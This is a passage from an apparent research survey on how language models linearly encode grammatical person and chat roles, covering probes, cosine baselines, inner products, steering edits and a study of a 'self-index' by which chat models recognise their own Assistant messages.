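The formulas also show that two of the four claims conflict. The offset from "you" to "I" is 2(P + Q) in Assistant messages and 2(P − Q) in User messages. If the offset is the same in both roles, Q is zero and a linear probe cannot read the referent from the centroids. A chat model that linearly encodes whom "I" and "you" refer to must therefore have different pronoun offsets in the two roles. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models have a usable Q.

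The choice of variable can make a linear representation look non-linear, as happened with a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes told black discs from white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, which looked like evidence of a non-linear representation. When researchers instead probed for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99 percent at the fourth of seven layers. A disc's colour is the product of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, just as the referent is the product of pronoun and role. In a chat model, the referent might likewise be easy to read, and "I" versus "you" much harder to find.

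### How small a cosine has to be

Orthogonal directions have a cosine of zero. Measured cosines are almost never exactly zero, so researchers call directions near-orthogonal when the cosine is small. What counts as small depends on the number of dimensions. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) states that the cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/n. In 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is therefore 1/64, or about 0.016, and about 95 percent of random pairs have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031.

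Suppose the directions for grammatical person and role have a cosine of 0.1. The angle between them is 84 degrees, which is close to a right angle, but a cosine of 0.1 is 6.4 standard deviations from zero. Two random directions would almost never be so closely aligned, so the model's directions probably share something. A cosine of 0.01 is typical of random directions, so it isn't evidence that training has kept person and role apart.

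The figure of 0.016 assumes that all dimensions have the same variance. In real models, a few dimensions have far more variance than the rest (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026, *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*). If the directions come from this uneven distribution, n has to be the effective number of dimensions defined earlier. With 100 effective dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.1, so a cosine of 0.1 is unremarkable. A better baseline than the formula would be the cosines between directions for unrelated properties, or between directions fitted with shuffled labels, from the same layer of the same model.

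### Orthogonal under which inner product?

Whether two directions are orthogonal also depends on the inner product used to measure angles. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a dot product of 1 − 1 = 0, so they are orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. If the first axis counts four times as much, the same vectors have an inner product of 4 − 1 = 3 and each has a squared length of 4 + 1 = 5, so their cosine is 3/5, or 0.6.

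Park and colleagues show that training alone doesn't determine the right weights. They consider the last step of a language model, where the final activation λ(x) for a text x and an output vector γ(y) for each word y give the probability of the next word:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

If we double the first coordinate of every word vector γ and halve the first coordinate of every activation λ, all these products stay the same, and so do all predictions, but the angles between the word vectors change. More generally, any invertible linear transformation of the word vectors preserves the products and predictions if we apply its inverse transpose to the activations, but it can change the angles.

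Yao, Li and Liu extend the argument to the inside of the model. Attention compares vectors called queries and keys, and a similar pair of changes can alter the angles among the keys without altering what the model computes. These changes don't affect the residual stream, so they don't undermine cosines measured there. They also show that cosines and PCA require an inner product, but a difference of means does not. A study can therefore find a direction for "I" versus "she" without assuming anything about angles, then introduce such an assumption when it compares that direction with another.

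The solution that Park and colleagues propose is to choose an inner product that fits the structure of language. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" illustrate, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not. A causal inner product is one that makes all causally separable concepts orthogonal. To find one, the researchers assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept reveals little about the value of the other. This leaves a family of possible inner products, from which they choose

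⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. It gives less weight to directions in which those vectors vary a great deal. The matrix Cov(γ)⁻¹ also turns a concept's direction among the word vectors into a vector for editing activations. According to their theorems, adding this vector makes the target concept more likely and leaves causally separable ones unchanged.

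They tested the theory on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts, including the change from a verb's base form to its third-person singular. For each concept, they took pairs of words such as "king" and "queen" and checked whether the difference between each pair pointed in the direction calculated from the other pairs. The differences were much better aligned than those between random words for every concept except the one linking things to their parts. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, and the larger inner products occurred mainly among verb forms and among language pairs. They could also edit the model's output. Its most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king", and a moderate push in the gender direction changed it to "queen".

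The evidence for common directions and for edits is stronger than the evidence that orthogonality is meaningful. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same orthogonality occurs almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Whitening, the rescaling by Cov(γ)⁻¹ᐟ², may be part of the reason, since Lee and colleagues cite work in which it made even random vectors nearly orthogonal.

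A similar dispute concerns hierarchical concepts, such as animal and mammal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to these concepts. The extended theory predicts that the difference between the mammal and animal vectors is orthogonal to the animal vector. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) found approximately this pattern in Gemma 2B, but argues that word co-occurrence statistics can produce it without any special mechanism for hierarchy.

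Acharya and colleagues tested whether the causal inner product helps transfer a concept's direction from one language to another. They compared the real covariance matrix with fake ones with the same variances along random axes. Across 68 combinations of model and language pair, the real matrix beat a plain alignment 50.3 percent of the time and the fake ones 51.0 percent. The result covers only one use of the inner product, but it gives no evidence that the choice of axes matters.

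The theory also covers only the final layer, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, whereas experimenters usually find that probes and edits work best in the middle layers. Its concepts are properties of output words, which include the choice between "I" and "you" as the next word but not the role of a message that the model is reading. There is no established theory for choosing an inner product for person and role in the middle layers of a chat model, so a cosine between their directions means little without the chance level for that inner product.

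### Separate directions, joint effects

Probes can read two features separately even when the features' directions aren't orthogonal. Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector that a feature adds to an activation from the vector that a probe uses to read it. Suppose grammatical person adds (1, 0) and role adds (1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.71. A probe with weights (1, −1) outputs 1 for person and 0 for role, and a probe with weights (0, 1) outputs 0 for person and 1 for role. Each probe's vector has to be orthogonal or nearly orthogonal to the vector that the other feature adds, but the two added vectors can point in similar directions.

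Nor does orthogonality stop the model from combining two properties later on. Suppose that at some layer P and R are orthogonal and Q is zero. A single unit in the next feed-forward network can read p along one direction and r along the other and output

max(0, p + r − 1)

This is 1 for "I" in an Assistant message and 0 in the other three cells, so it equals (1 + p + r + pr)/4, where pr is the interaction. One layer has turned two orthogonal main effects into information about the referent. A linear probe can read that information from the next layer if the unit writes its output in a new direction.

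Many models also rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to a layer. If the person component is 3 and the role component is 4, the activation has length 5, and rescaling it to length 1 makes the person component 0.6. Steering the role component up to 8 reduces the rescaled person component to 0.35, even though the edit was orthogonal to the person direction. A cosine of zero between person and role therefore describes only their geometry at one layer. To find out whether they affect behaviour separately, an experimenter has to edit each one and look at the output.

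### Regions instead of directions

All the methods so far look for a direction that has the same meaning throughout activation space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, argue that this overlooks concepts with a more complicated shape. They divide the space into up to 32,000 regions, each with its own centroid and a few directions of local variation. An activation in region k is

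h = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

where the ten columns of Wₖ span the local variation, z contains the position within it, and ε is noise. They fitted the regions for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B without labels, each time using 100 million activations.

Some regions were narrow, such as one containing the word "in" in different contexts. Others were broad and covered a theme such as films or emotions. Gemma's regions were more often narrow, while most of Llama's remained broad even with 32,000 regions. If a model had a narrow region for the token "I", the region would correspond to the pronoun, and who was speaking could appear only as variation within it. The local direction for the speaker might then differ from the one in the region for "you".

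Regions also proved useful for edits. A centroid is a place rather than a displacement, so the researchers moved activations part of the way towards it:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αμₖ

In most settings this steered the models better than directions from sparse autoencoders, a common unsupervised method that represents each activation as a sum of a few directions from one large dictionary. The regions also outperformed a strong supervised baseline on five of eight tasks that involved locating the part of an activation that carries a given variable, and they were often competitive with the best supervised method.

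A global direction can still be a useful summary when local offsets differ. Suppose changing "she" to "I" adds (1, 1) in one region and (1, −1) in another. The average offset, (1, 0), has a cosine of 0.71 with each. In both regions, a probe along this average can separate the pronouns, and steering along it moves activations partly in the right direction. A global direction fails only when the local offsets largely cancel, as they would for "I" and "you" if Q were much larger than P.

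*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) goes further and argues that the design of language models forces them to use common directions. The final layer reads activations linearly, and so does the part of attention that copies information between tokens. The paper proves that any feature read linearly must lie in the same subspace in every context. In 91.5 percent of Llama-3-8B's attention heads, for instance, the activations for a country's name were closer to those for descriptions of the same country, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", than to those for descriptions of other countries.

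They also trained a small model on division modulo 97 with a non-linear output layer. The model reached about 95 percent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 percent. In other training runs, the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. This supports their view that linear readers encourage linear structure. It also shows that a network can use information that a linear probe can't recover.

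The theorem covers only features that, by its definition, one linear reader can recover in every context. Feed-forward networks apply a non-linear step to what they read, so a model could use the speaker's identity differently in different regions without violating the theorem. An experimenter could test this by fitting the direction for "I" versus "she" separately in each region, then checking how much better these local directions predict and steer on new sentences than a single global direction.

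## First, second and third person as grammatical features

First, second and third person separate most clearly in vectors for single Polish words, but those vectors contain nothing about who is speaking. Language models compute a new vector each time a word occurs, so their activations could link a pronoun to its speaker. Researchers have studied tense, number and gender closely in these activations, but person less so.

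### Vectors for single words

Polish verbs mark person in their endings. "Schowam" means "I will hide", "schowasz" means "you will hide", and "schowa" means "he or she will hide". Orzechowska and Baayen (2026), in *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics*, tested whether the vectors for such words reveal their grammatical categories. They used ready-made vectors from fastText, a program that gives each word 300 numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. They were mainly interested in consonant clusters, so their list of about 8,000 word forms contains only words that begin with one, such as "schowam".

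To predict person, they fitted a linear discriminant analysis on all the relevant verb forms but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every form. It was right 99 percent of the time, whereas always guessing third person would have been right 60 percent of the time. It correctly classified 494 of 501 first-person forms, 611 of 630 second-person forms and 1,713 of 1,722 third-person forms. The most common mistake, made 15 times, was classifying a second-person form as first person.

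Part of this accuracy may come from spelling. FastText builds a word's vector from vectors for its letter sequences. "Schowacie" and "wpiszecie" both address more than one person, and their vectors share a component because both words end in "-cie". Leaving out one word at a time doesn't prevent this, since other words with the same ending remain in the data. Orzechowska and Baayen also ran their analyses on vectors from Word2vec, which treats every word as indivisible. Parts of speech became harder to predict, but the scores stayed well above those for always guessing the most common one. The contexts in which words occur must therefore carry some grammatical information on their own, but the 99 percent accuracy for person includes any contribution from the endings.

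The researchers also plotted the vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to place similar vectors near each other. Third-person forms lie apart from first- and second-person forms. First- and second-person plurals share a cluster, while the singulars form more separate ones. Third-person forms divide further by number, gender and tense. For example, feminine singular forms in the past tense, such as "schowała" ("she hid"), occupy their own area.

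These other properties can help a classifier predict person. The analysis appears to include imperatives, since its 2,853 forms equal the study's 2,481 tensed verbs plus its 372 imperatives. A one-word imperative in Polish can be second person ("schowaj", meaning "hide") or first-person plural ("schowajmy", meaning "let's hide"), but a third-person command needs the extra word "niech", so anything in a vector that marks the form as an imperative also rules out third person. Comparing persons within a single mood, tense and number would remove such clues.

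High accuracy also does not show that changing the person of a verb always shifts its vector by the same amount in the same direction. Orzechowska and Baayen tested this for number by subtracting one vector from the other in 755 pairs of singular and plural forms. If the plural were a constant offset, these differences would contain no information about a word's case, the category that marks its function in the sentence. But a discriminant analysis predicted the case from the difference with 91 percent accuracy, compared with 34 percent for always guessing the most common case. Plural endings vary by case in Polish, so spelling could again be partly responsible, but the accuracy was still 82 percent with Word2vec. The offset for number therefore varies, even though number can be predicted from the vectors with 96 percent accuracy. The same test for person would subtract the vector for "schowa"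 from that for "schowam", repeat this for many other verbs, and check whether the differences depend on tense or number.

Such a test couldn't show anything about speakers, because these methods give each spelling one vector for all texts. "Schowam" has the same vector in a user's message, a chatbot's reply and a line of dialogue in a novel. So in the notation for the four chat cells, the role effect R and the interaction Q are exactly zero. The vectors also don't separate different words with the same spelling. For example, "stali" can mean "they stood" or be a form of the noun for steel. The researchers kept only the most frequent reading of each such form.

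### Early work on models that read sentences

BERT, an early language model, computes a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, using the words on both sides of it. *TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool for exploring the shape of such collections of vectors. The tool sorts the vectors by length into overlapping ranges, groups nearby vectors within each range, and connects any two groups that share a vector. The resulting graph can contain branches or loops. The groups are based on distances in the full space, unlike clusters on a t-SNE map.

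If first-person forms such as "me" and "my" had their own branch in a graph of this kind, we would know that BERT gives them similar vectors, but not why. The two words might already have similar embeddings before BERT uses any context. A branch also doesn't provide an error rate or a direction to test on "I" and "we". Rathore and colleagues present the tool's use on BERT as a way to generate hypotheses that other methods then have to test.

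In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) tested whether multilingual models use the same neurons for the same grammatical category in different languages. A neuron here is one of the numbers that make up an activation. They studied 14 categories, including person. For each language and category, they trained a linear probe that could work with any subset of neurons, then selected the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer. No dictionary word appeared in any form in both the training and test data, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising vocabulary.

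The researchers then counted how many of the 50 neurons each pair of languages shared. Two random sets of 50 from the 768 neurons of m-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT, would share about three. The table gives the proportion of language pairs with significantly more overlap than chance, for person and three other categories.

| Category | Language pairs | m-BERT | XLM-R-base | XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
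| Person | 276 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Tense | 325 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Gender | 378 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Number | 666 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

The neurons for person overlapped significantly in at most a quarter of the language pairs, about as often as those for tense and much less often than those for number. But a model could still represent person the same way across languages. If the direction for person has small weights on hundreds of neurons, two probes may pick different neurons even when the direction is identical. Stańczak and colleagues also corrected for the large number of comparisons, which made the significance threshold strict. Their labels record the grammatical form of a word, so even a large overlap would have been evidence about pronouns and verb forms but not about speakers.

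### Sparse autoencoders and shared grammatical features

Later studies replaced neurons with directions, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, cite a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They used sparse autoencoders to look for directions with a clearer meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation x by

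x ≈ b + f₁(x) v₁ + f₂(x) v₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each vᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that direction in x. The directions, which researchers call features, outnumber the dimensions of the activation, in this case by eight to one. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalises the use of many features at once, so most strengths are zero for any given activation. Researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

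Brinkmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, which was trained mainly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages. For each grammatical concept in each language, they also trained a probe on the summed activations of whole sentences and found the 32 features that influenced it most. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Removing every feature shared by at least two languages from Llama's activations lowered the probes' average performance to 61 percent, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64 percent.

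Brinkmann and colleagues also changed what the models wrote by setting a single feature to an unusually high or low strength while a model was translating a sentence. This often turned present tense into past, masculine into feminine, or singular into plural. These experiments didn't include person, and none of the results the researchers discuss individually concerns it.

Inferring a shared feature for person from those for number and gender would be risky, because person changes with the speaker. The singular and the feminine remain appropriate for a woman whoever is speaking, but others call her "she" and she calls herself "I". Tense is a closer parallel because it also depends on the speech situation, though it depends on when someone speaks rather than on the participants.

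### The project on "I" and "you"

*Grammatical Person Representation in Large Language Models*, a note published in December 2025, describes a plan to look for a linear difference between "I" and "you", edit activations along the resulting directions, and observe the output. The plan also includes relating the representation of person to the personas that a model adopts. The note reports no results and names no model or dataset.

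As the four chat cells show, a direction fitted on "I" and "you" in User messages alone might separate the two participants instead of the two pronouns. Testing it on Assistant messages would settle this, because "I" would switch sides only if the direction separates the participants.

### What a full test of person would require

None of these studies reports any of the four main results needed to show how a chat model represents person. The first is a direction for person that works on verbs and pronouns absent from the data used to find it. The second is a comparison of the offset between "she" and "I" across tenses, numbers and roles. The third is an edit that changes the person of the model's own output, and the fourth is an experiment that rules out other explanations for that change. Work on tense, number and third-person pronouns provides methods for most of these.

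*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studied tense together with aspect, which distinguishes forms such as "she drives", "she is driving" and "she has driven". English combines three tenses with four aspects, so either can change while the other stays the same. The study used 1,543 sentences for fitting, each with only one tense and one aspect, and 281 sentences from another collection for evaluation. Similar data for person would take more care, since even "I told her" contains both first and third person.

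In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the best probes identified tense almost perfectly and were nearly as good at aspect. The probes already did well on the embeddings, before the models had combined any words, so much of the information was available from the wording alone. The direction from past to future was nearly orthogonal to the direction from perfect to progressive, with a cosine of 0.02. Random directions in a space of this size are also nearly orthogonal, with cosines mostly within 0.03 of zero.

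Klerings and colleagues steered models from one tense to another by adding the direction for the new tense and, in some versions, subtracting the direction for the old one. They counted an output as a success only if a probe detected the intended tense or aspect and the text was complete and not repetitive. A separate measure, selectivity, also required the other property to stay the same. When the models could write any sentence, steering succeeded for tense in 94 percent of cases with Llama and 96 percent with Qwen, and for aspect in 66 and 51 percent. When examples in the prompt favoured a different form, success rates ranged from 18 to 73 percent. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the layer and steering strength that worked best.

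The equivalent for person would be to turn "She closes her shop at six" into "I close my shop at six" while keeping the tense and topic the same. But an edit could do this just by making the word "I" more probable, because once the model has written "I", the rules of English make "close" and "my" likely even without further steering.

Editing the activations at a word already in the prompt avoids this problem. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, did this for number in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. After "the men in the park", the model normally continues with a plural verb such as "are". Removing certain plural features from the activations at the subject noun made the model produce singular verbs such as "is", although the text was unchanged. Adding these features to singular nouns made it produce plural verbs.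 Other features found on plural nouns made no difference to the verb, so not every feature that tracks number helps to choose the verb form. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

An experimenter could give a model the words "She hurt" and replace the component for grammatical person at "She" with the one from "I" in "I hurt". If the model uses that component for agreement, its next word should change from "herself" to "myself". A component that only identifies the word "I" might cause the same change, so it would be better to find the direction using other pronouns. A direction for person fitted on "we" and "they" should still produce "myself". If it produced "ourselves", it would also encode number.

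Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that features for the singular were less effective than those for the plural. They infer that the model uses a privative representation, in which plural nouns carry a mark and singular nouns have no equivalent. Person could work the same way, with marks for first and second person and none for third. A difference-of-means direction wouldn't show whether it does, because the vector from "she" to "I" might consist entirely of a first-person mark, or it might combine that mark with the removal of a third-person one. To find out, an experimenter would have to look for a separate direction for each person, then add and remove them one at a time.

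A successful edit doesn't show how the model normally chooses a pronoun. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares three explanations for how models choose between "he", "she" and "they". In one example, a text introduces a technician as "they", mentions a customer as "she", and then requires a pronoun for the technician. A model that tracks which pronoun belongs to whom will produce "they", one that repeats the latest pronoun will produce "she", and one that follows the stereotype for the occupation will produce "he".

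For each explanation, the researchers trained a rotation of the activation space so that a few new coordinates would carry the relevant information. They then replaced those coordinates with the values from another text, reversed the rotation and checked whether the model chose the predicted pronoun. They found coordinates for all three explanations, but no single one accounted for the models' choices. A weighted combination of the three predicted 91 to 99.5 percent of those choices, depending on the model.

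A trained rotation can exploit any difference between texts, so Trinley and colleagues also tested each rotation on data designed for the other explanations. In Gemma-2-9B, the coordinates for repeating the latest pronoun gave the predicted result 99 percent of the time on the data designed for that explanation, but 12 and 0 percent of the time on the other two datasets. The coordinates for remembered pronouns and stereotypes were much harder to tell apart. The researchers traced both to a shared set of attention heads that copy an occupation and its pronoun as a unit.

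All the pronouns in this study are third person, so it cannot show how a model chooses between "I" and "she". But the same design would work in a chat. Suppose a user writes "I lost the keys, and she is angry. Who lost the keys?" and the assistant has to answer with a pronoun. The correct answer is "you". Repeating the latest pronoun would give "she", and copying the subject of the matching clause would give "I". Because these answers differ, swapping activations between such messages could reveal whether the model keeps track of the person or copies a word.

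## Whose message it is: the Assistant, User and System roles

When a user writes "I lost the keys" and asks who lost them, a model can reliably answer "you" only if its activations carry information about who sent the message. Li and colleagues looked for this information by placing the same texts in Assistant, User and System messages and comparing the activations in 25 open-weight chat models. In 13 models, the activations for the Assistant version stood apart from those for the other two, a difference they call a self-index. Seven of the 13 were also at least 10 percentage points more likely to say they had written the message when it was in the Assistant role than when it was in either of the others.

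### One text in three roles

The researchers wrote 150 neutral descriptions of 49 to 65 tokens each. One, for example, describes a ledger page with three numbered entries. None contains a first- or second-person word, a role name or an instruction, so the comparison changes the role without involving grammatical person. In the four chat cells, by contrast, role and pronoun both matter. The texts come in 30 wordings, each with five versions that differ only in their numbers. The researchers fitted directions on 15 wordings and tested them on the 75 held-out texts from the other 15.

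In the main test, the text opens the conversation as an Assistant, User or System message. A User message follows, with either a question or the request "Please respond based on the above." Everything after the text's header is the same in all three versions, apart from any formatting the template adds to an Assistant message. In a second arrangement, closer to a normal chat, the user first asks for a short description and the text comes next.

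In simplified notation, the activation for a text in role r is

h(r) = c + a(r) u + e(r)

where c is the content and u is the own-role offset. The factor a(r) is 1 for an Assistant message and 0 for a User or System message. The remainder e(r) covers everything else that depends on the role, including differences between User and System. A real model may combine content and role in ways that a sum can't express, but the equation explains how it could carry the offset without using it, if later layers read only along directions orthogonal to u.

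### Is the Assistant version the odd one out?

If the offset is large compared with the remainders, the User and System versions should lie close together and the Assistant version further away. Li and colleagues measure this with the ratio

R(A) = D(U,S) / (½ [D(A,U) + D(A,S)])

where D is the distance between the activations for the same text in two roles. Suppose the offset has length 3 and each role adds a remainder of length 1, all at right angles. D(U,S) is then √2 and the other two distances are √11, so R(A) is 0.43. Without the offset, all three distances would be equal and R(A) would be 1.

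They calculate the same ratio for the other two roles. A layer carries the self-index if R(A) is the smallest of the three ratios for at least 80 percent of the held-out texts, which means that User and System are the closest pair in those texts. They apply this test to the activation averaged over the message and to the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins. A model has a self-index if any layer beyond the first third of its depth passes the test on either activation.

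This criterion is easier to meet than it looks, because one of three distances is almost always the shortest. If the role outside the closest pair were arbitrary but the same for every text, about a third of the models, or eight of 25, would pass at any given layer. The number could be higher because a model can pass at any of dozens of layers. The count of 13 is therefore weak evidence by itself that training has made the model's own role special.

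A second measure tests whether the difference affects the model's predictions. At each token of the text, the researchers compare the next-token predictions in two roles by their divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

which is zero when the predictions P and Q agree. They then divide the divergence between the Assistant version and each of the others by the divergence between User and System.

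For small differences, this ratio should be about 1/R(A)² at the last layer, provided that the output step is neither especially sensitive nor insensitive to the own-role offset. In the example it would be 5.5. Across the 25 models, the measured ratios followed the last-layer geometry with a rank correlation of 0.94. The offset therefore changes predictions even when nobody asks about the source of the message. But because the ratios match the geometry so closely, the divergence adds little independent evidence about which models have an index.

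The third measure is how much of the difference between roles persists through the message. The header comes before the text, so its effect might fade after a few words. The researchers subtract one role's activations from another's at every token, keep the part of the difference that is shared across texts with different wordings, and compare its magnitude in the first and last thirds of the message. A value of 0.5 means that the shared difference is half as large in the last third as in the first.

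Any earlier change to a prompt can affect later activations, so both measures need a control. For the control, the researchers put the text in a User message in both versions and introduced it as "the hospital's record" in one and "the school's record" in the other. They used 32 such pairs of words, including names, places and feelings. Switching from User to System changed the predictions more than switching one ordinary word for another. The median factor was 1.2 to 2.9 in different groups of models, with no clear relation to whether a model had a self-index. The additional effect of the Assistant role increased with a model's level, from no index to an index alone to an index with recognition. The rank correlation was 0.68 for divergence and 0.61 for persistence.

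These results suggest that training a model on marked assistant turns is not enough to make it treat them as special. All 25 models had such training, yet in the 12 without an index, the median divergence for the Assistant version was only 0.46 times the divergence between User and System.

### An index with and without recognition

To test recognition, Li and colleagues asked "Who wrote the message before this question?" and offered the answers "You (the AI assistant)", "The user" and "The system". They varied the order of the options. They also tested models with and without written reasoning before the answer, depending on what each template allows. A model counted as recognising its own messages if it chose "you" for Assistant messages at least 10 percentage points more often than for User or System messages.

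Qwen3.8-27B is the clearest example. In its input embeddings, the words "assistant", "user" and "system" are almost equally far apart, with an R(A) of 0.98. After the first layer, R(A) for the message text is 0.26, so the User and System versions are about four times closer to each other than to the Assistant version. The model carries the index at all 64 layers, both in the message and at the start of the reply. Without reasoning, it gave "you" an average probability of 0.77 for Assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the others. With reasoning, it chose "you" for 96 percent of Assistant messages and none of the others.

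Other models usually failed to recognise Assistant messages as their own, but the role still affected how often they said "you". EXAONE-4.0.1-32B chose "you" for 17 percent of Assistant messages, compared with 5 percent of System messages. GLM-5.3-Flash chose it for 46 percent of Assistant messages and MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B for 35 percent.

Six models had the index without recognition. GLM-4.6V-Flash carried the index at all 40 layers, but its immediate answers hardly depended on it. It gave "you" a probability of 0.55 for Assistant messages and 0.54 for one of the other roles. No model showed recognition without the index.

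If the two properties were unrelated, all seven recognising models would be among the 13 with an index 0.4 percent of the time. This calculation treats the models as independent, although two of the seven are Qwen3.8 models and two belong to the gpt-oss family. The result also holds at a stricter threshold of 90 percent of texts for the index. At 70 percent, 16 models have an index and the probability rises to 2.4 percent.

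### Removing and installing the index

The nesting suggests that recognition depends on the index, and editing activations tests this directly. At each layer, Li and colleagues took the differences between the Assistant and User activations for the fitting texts and found the eight directions that accounted for most of them. They then replaced an activation's component along these directions with that of the same text in the other role:

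x′ = x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

Here x is the activation being edited, y is the activation at the same place in the other version, and the columns of B are the eight directions. This extends the single-direction replacement to all eight. Removal gives an Assistant message the User component, and installation gives a User message the Assistant component. The edits apply at every layer to the message, the formatting after it and the question, but not to the role header or the reply.

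The table shows the rate of "you" before editing and how much of the gap between the Assistant and User rates each edit closed. A figure above 100 percent means the edit overshot. The random control replaces the component along eight random directions.

| Model | "You" for Assistant / User message | Removal | Random removal | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.80 / 0.04 | 100% | 2% | 65% |
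| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 0.97 / 0.00 | 99% | 3% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 / 0.00 | 99% | −6% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 / 0.00 | 97% | −1% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 / 0.09 | 130% | 36% | 126% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 / 0.05 | 90% | 21% | 103% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 / 0.00 | 100% | −2% | 9% |

Removing the eight directions eliminated almost all the claims in every model. Removing eight random directions did much less, although it closed a noticeable part of the small gaps in MiMo and EXAONE. Removing 64 random directions closed 68 percent of the gap in MiMo and 55 percent in EXAONE, so removing fewer directions gives a more specific result.

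Installation worked less consistently and was very weak in GLM-5.3-Flash, where even 64 directions closed only 21 percent of the gap. Installing eight directions on the message alone closed 75 percent of the difference in that model's next-token predictions, so the edit did change how the model processed the message. The eight directions are necessary for recognition in this model but far from sufficient, and something else is evidently required for it to answer "you".

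With or without the edits, every model correctly answered at least 93 percent of questions asking for the last number in the message or for an unrelated multiplication, so the edits didn't simply disrupt the models. In Qwen3.8-27B and the gpt-oss models, further edits confined to particular tokens or layers had most of their effect at the formatting tokens that end the message, and before the last third of the layers. The later layers still contained the index, but the models no longer used it there for the answer.

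### A game that depends on "I"

A model might use these directions only when someone asks about authorship. Li and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which one player, the setter, chooses a secret number. One message says "I'm the setter for this game", or something similar, and appears as either an Assistant or a User message. The user then tells the model to take its turn, without asking who wrote the earlier message. The model should reply "Go ahead" if it is the setter and give a number if it is the guesser.

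This is the study's closest test of whom "I" refers to. The same words make either the model or the user the setter, depending on the role they appear in, as in the chat table's two "I" cells. Before running the edits, the researchers required each model to distinguish the two cases in eight trial games and answer a control question correctly. Nine combinations of model, reasoning mode and system prompt passed.

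In gpt-oss-20b under one prompt, removing the index from the Assistant's message reduced the share of games in which the model acted as the setter by 53 percentage points. Installing it in the user's message raised that share by 56 points. Random edits, in any combination, changed the share by at most 2 points. In gpt-oss-120b, under the one prompt that passed, removal worked in every game and installation worked in 20 percent.

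The effects differed considerably between models. Installation raised GLM-5.3-Flash's setter share by 52 and 66 points under the two prompts, although it had barely affected the model's answers about authorship. Removal lowered the share by only 8 points under one prompt and not at all under the other. Only installation affected Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, and only removal affected it with reasoning. In all nine combinations, at least one edit had the predicted effect and none had the opposite effect.

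All the opening messages in the game use the first person, so the model could succeed by taking whatever part its own earlier message mentions. Opening with "You are the setter" would test whether the model follows this rule or understands the pronoun. The setter would then be the user after an Assistant message and the model after a User message, and each edit should have the opposite of its current effect.

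### What the templates add

The Assistant version often differs from the others in more than its role name. Qwen3.8-27B's template puts an empty reasoning block before an earlier Assistant message but not before a User or System message. When the researchers left out this block and let the model answer without reasoning, the index fell from 64 layers to 9 on the message text and disappeared at the start of the reply. The probability of "you" for Assistant messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10.

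Qwen's earlier models, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B, have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no self-index, so Li and colleagues infer that architecture alone doesn't produce one. They suggest that training in agent environments, where a model must distinguish its own actions from outside input, might produce it. But the older models' templates also differ in not adding the empty block. Without reasoning, the older models single out the Assistant version at six and 13 layers on the message text, close to the nine layers for Qwen3.8-27B without the block. So the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of the template.

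The block doesn't explain everything. With reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B kept the index without the block, at 51 layers on the message text and 31 at the start of the reply, and chose "you" for 63 percent of Assistant messages. When the researchers prevented the gpt-oss models from attending to the extra tokens in their template, the rate of "you" fell from 0.77 to 0.61 in gpt-oss-20b and only from 0.97 to 0.94 in gpt-oss-120b. Removing the index under these conditions still eliminated the claims.

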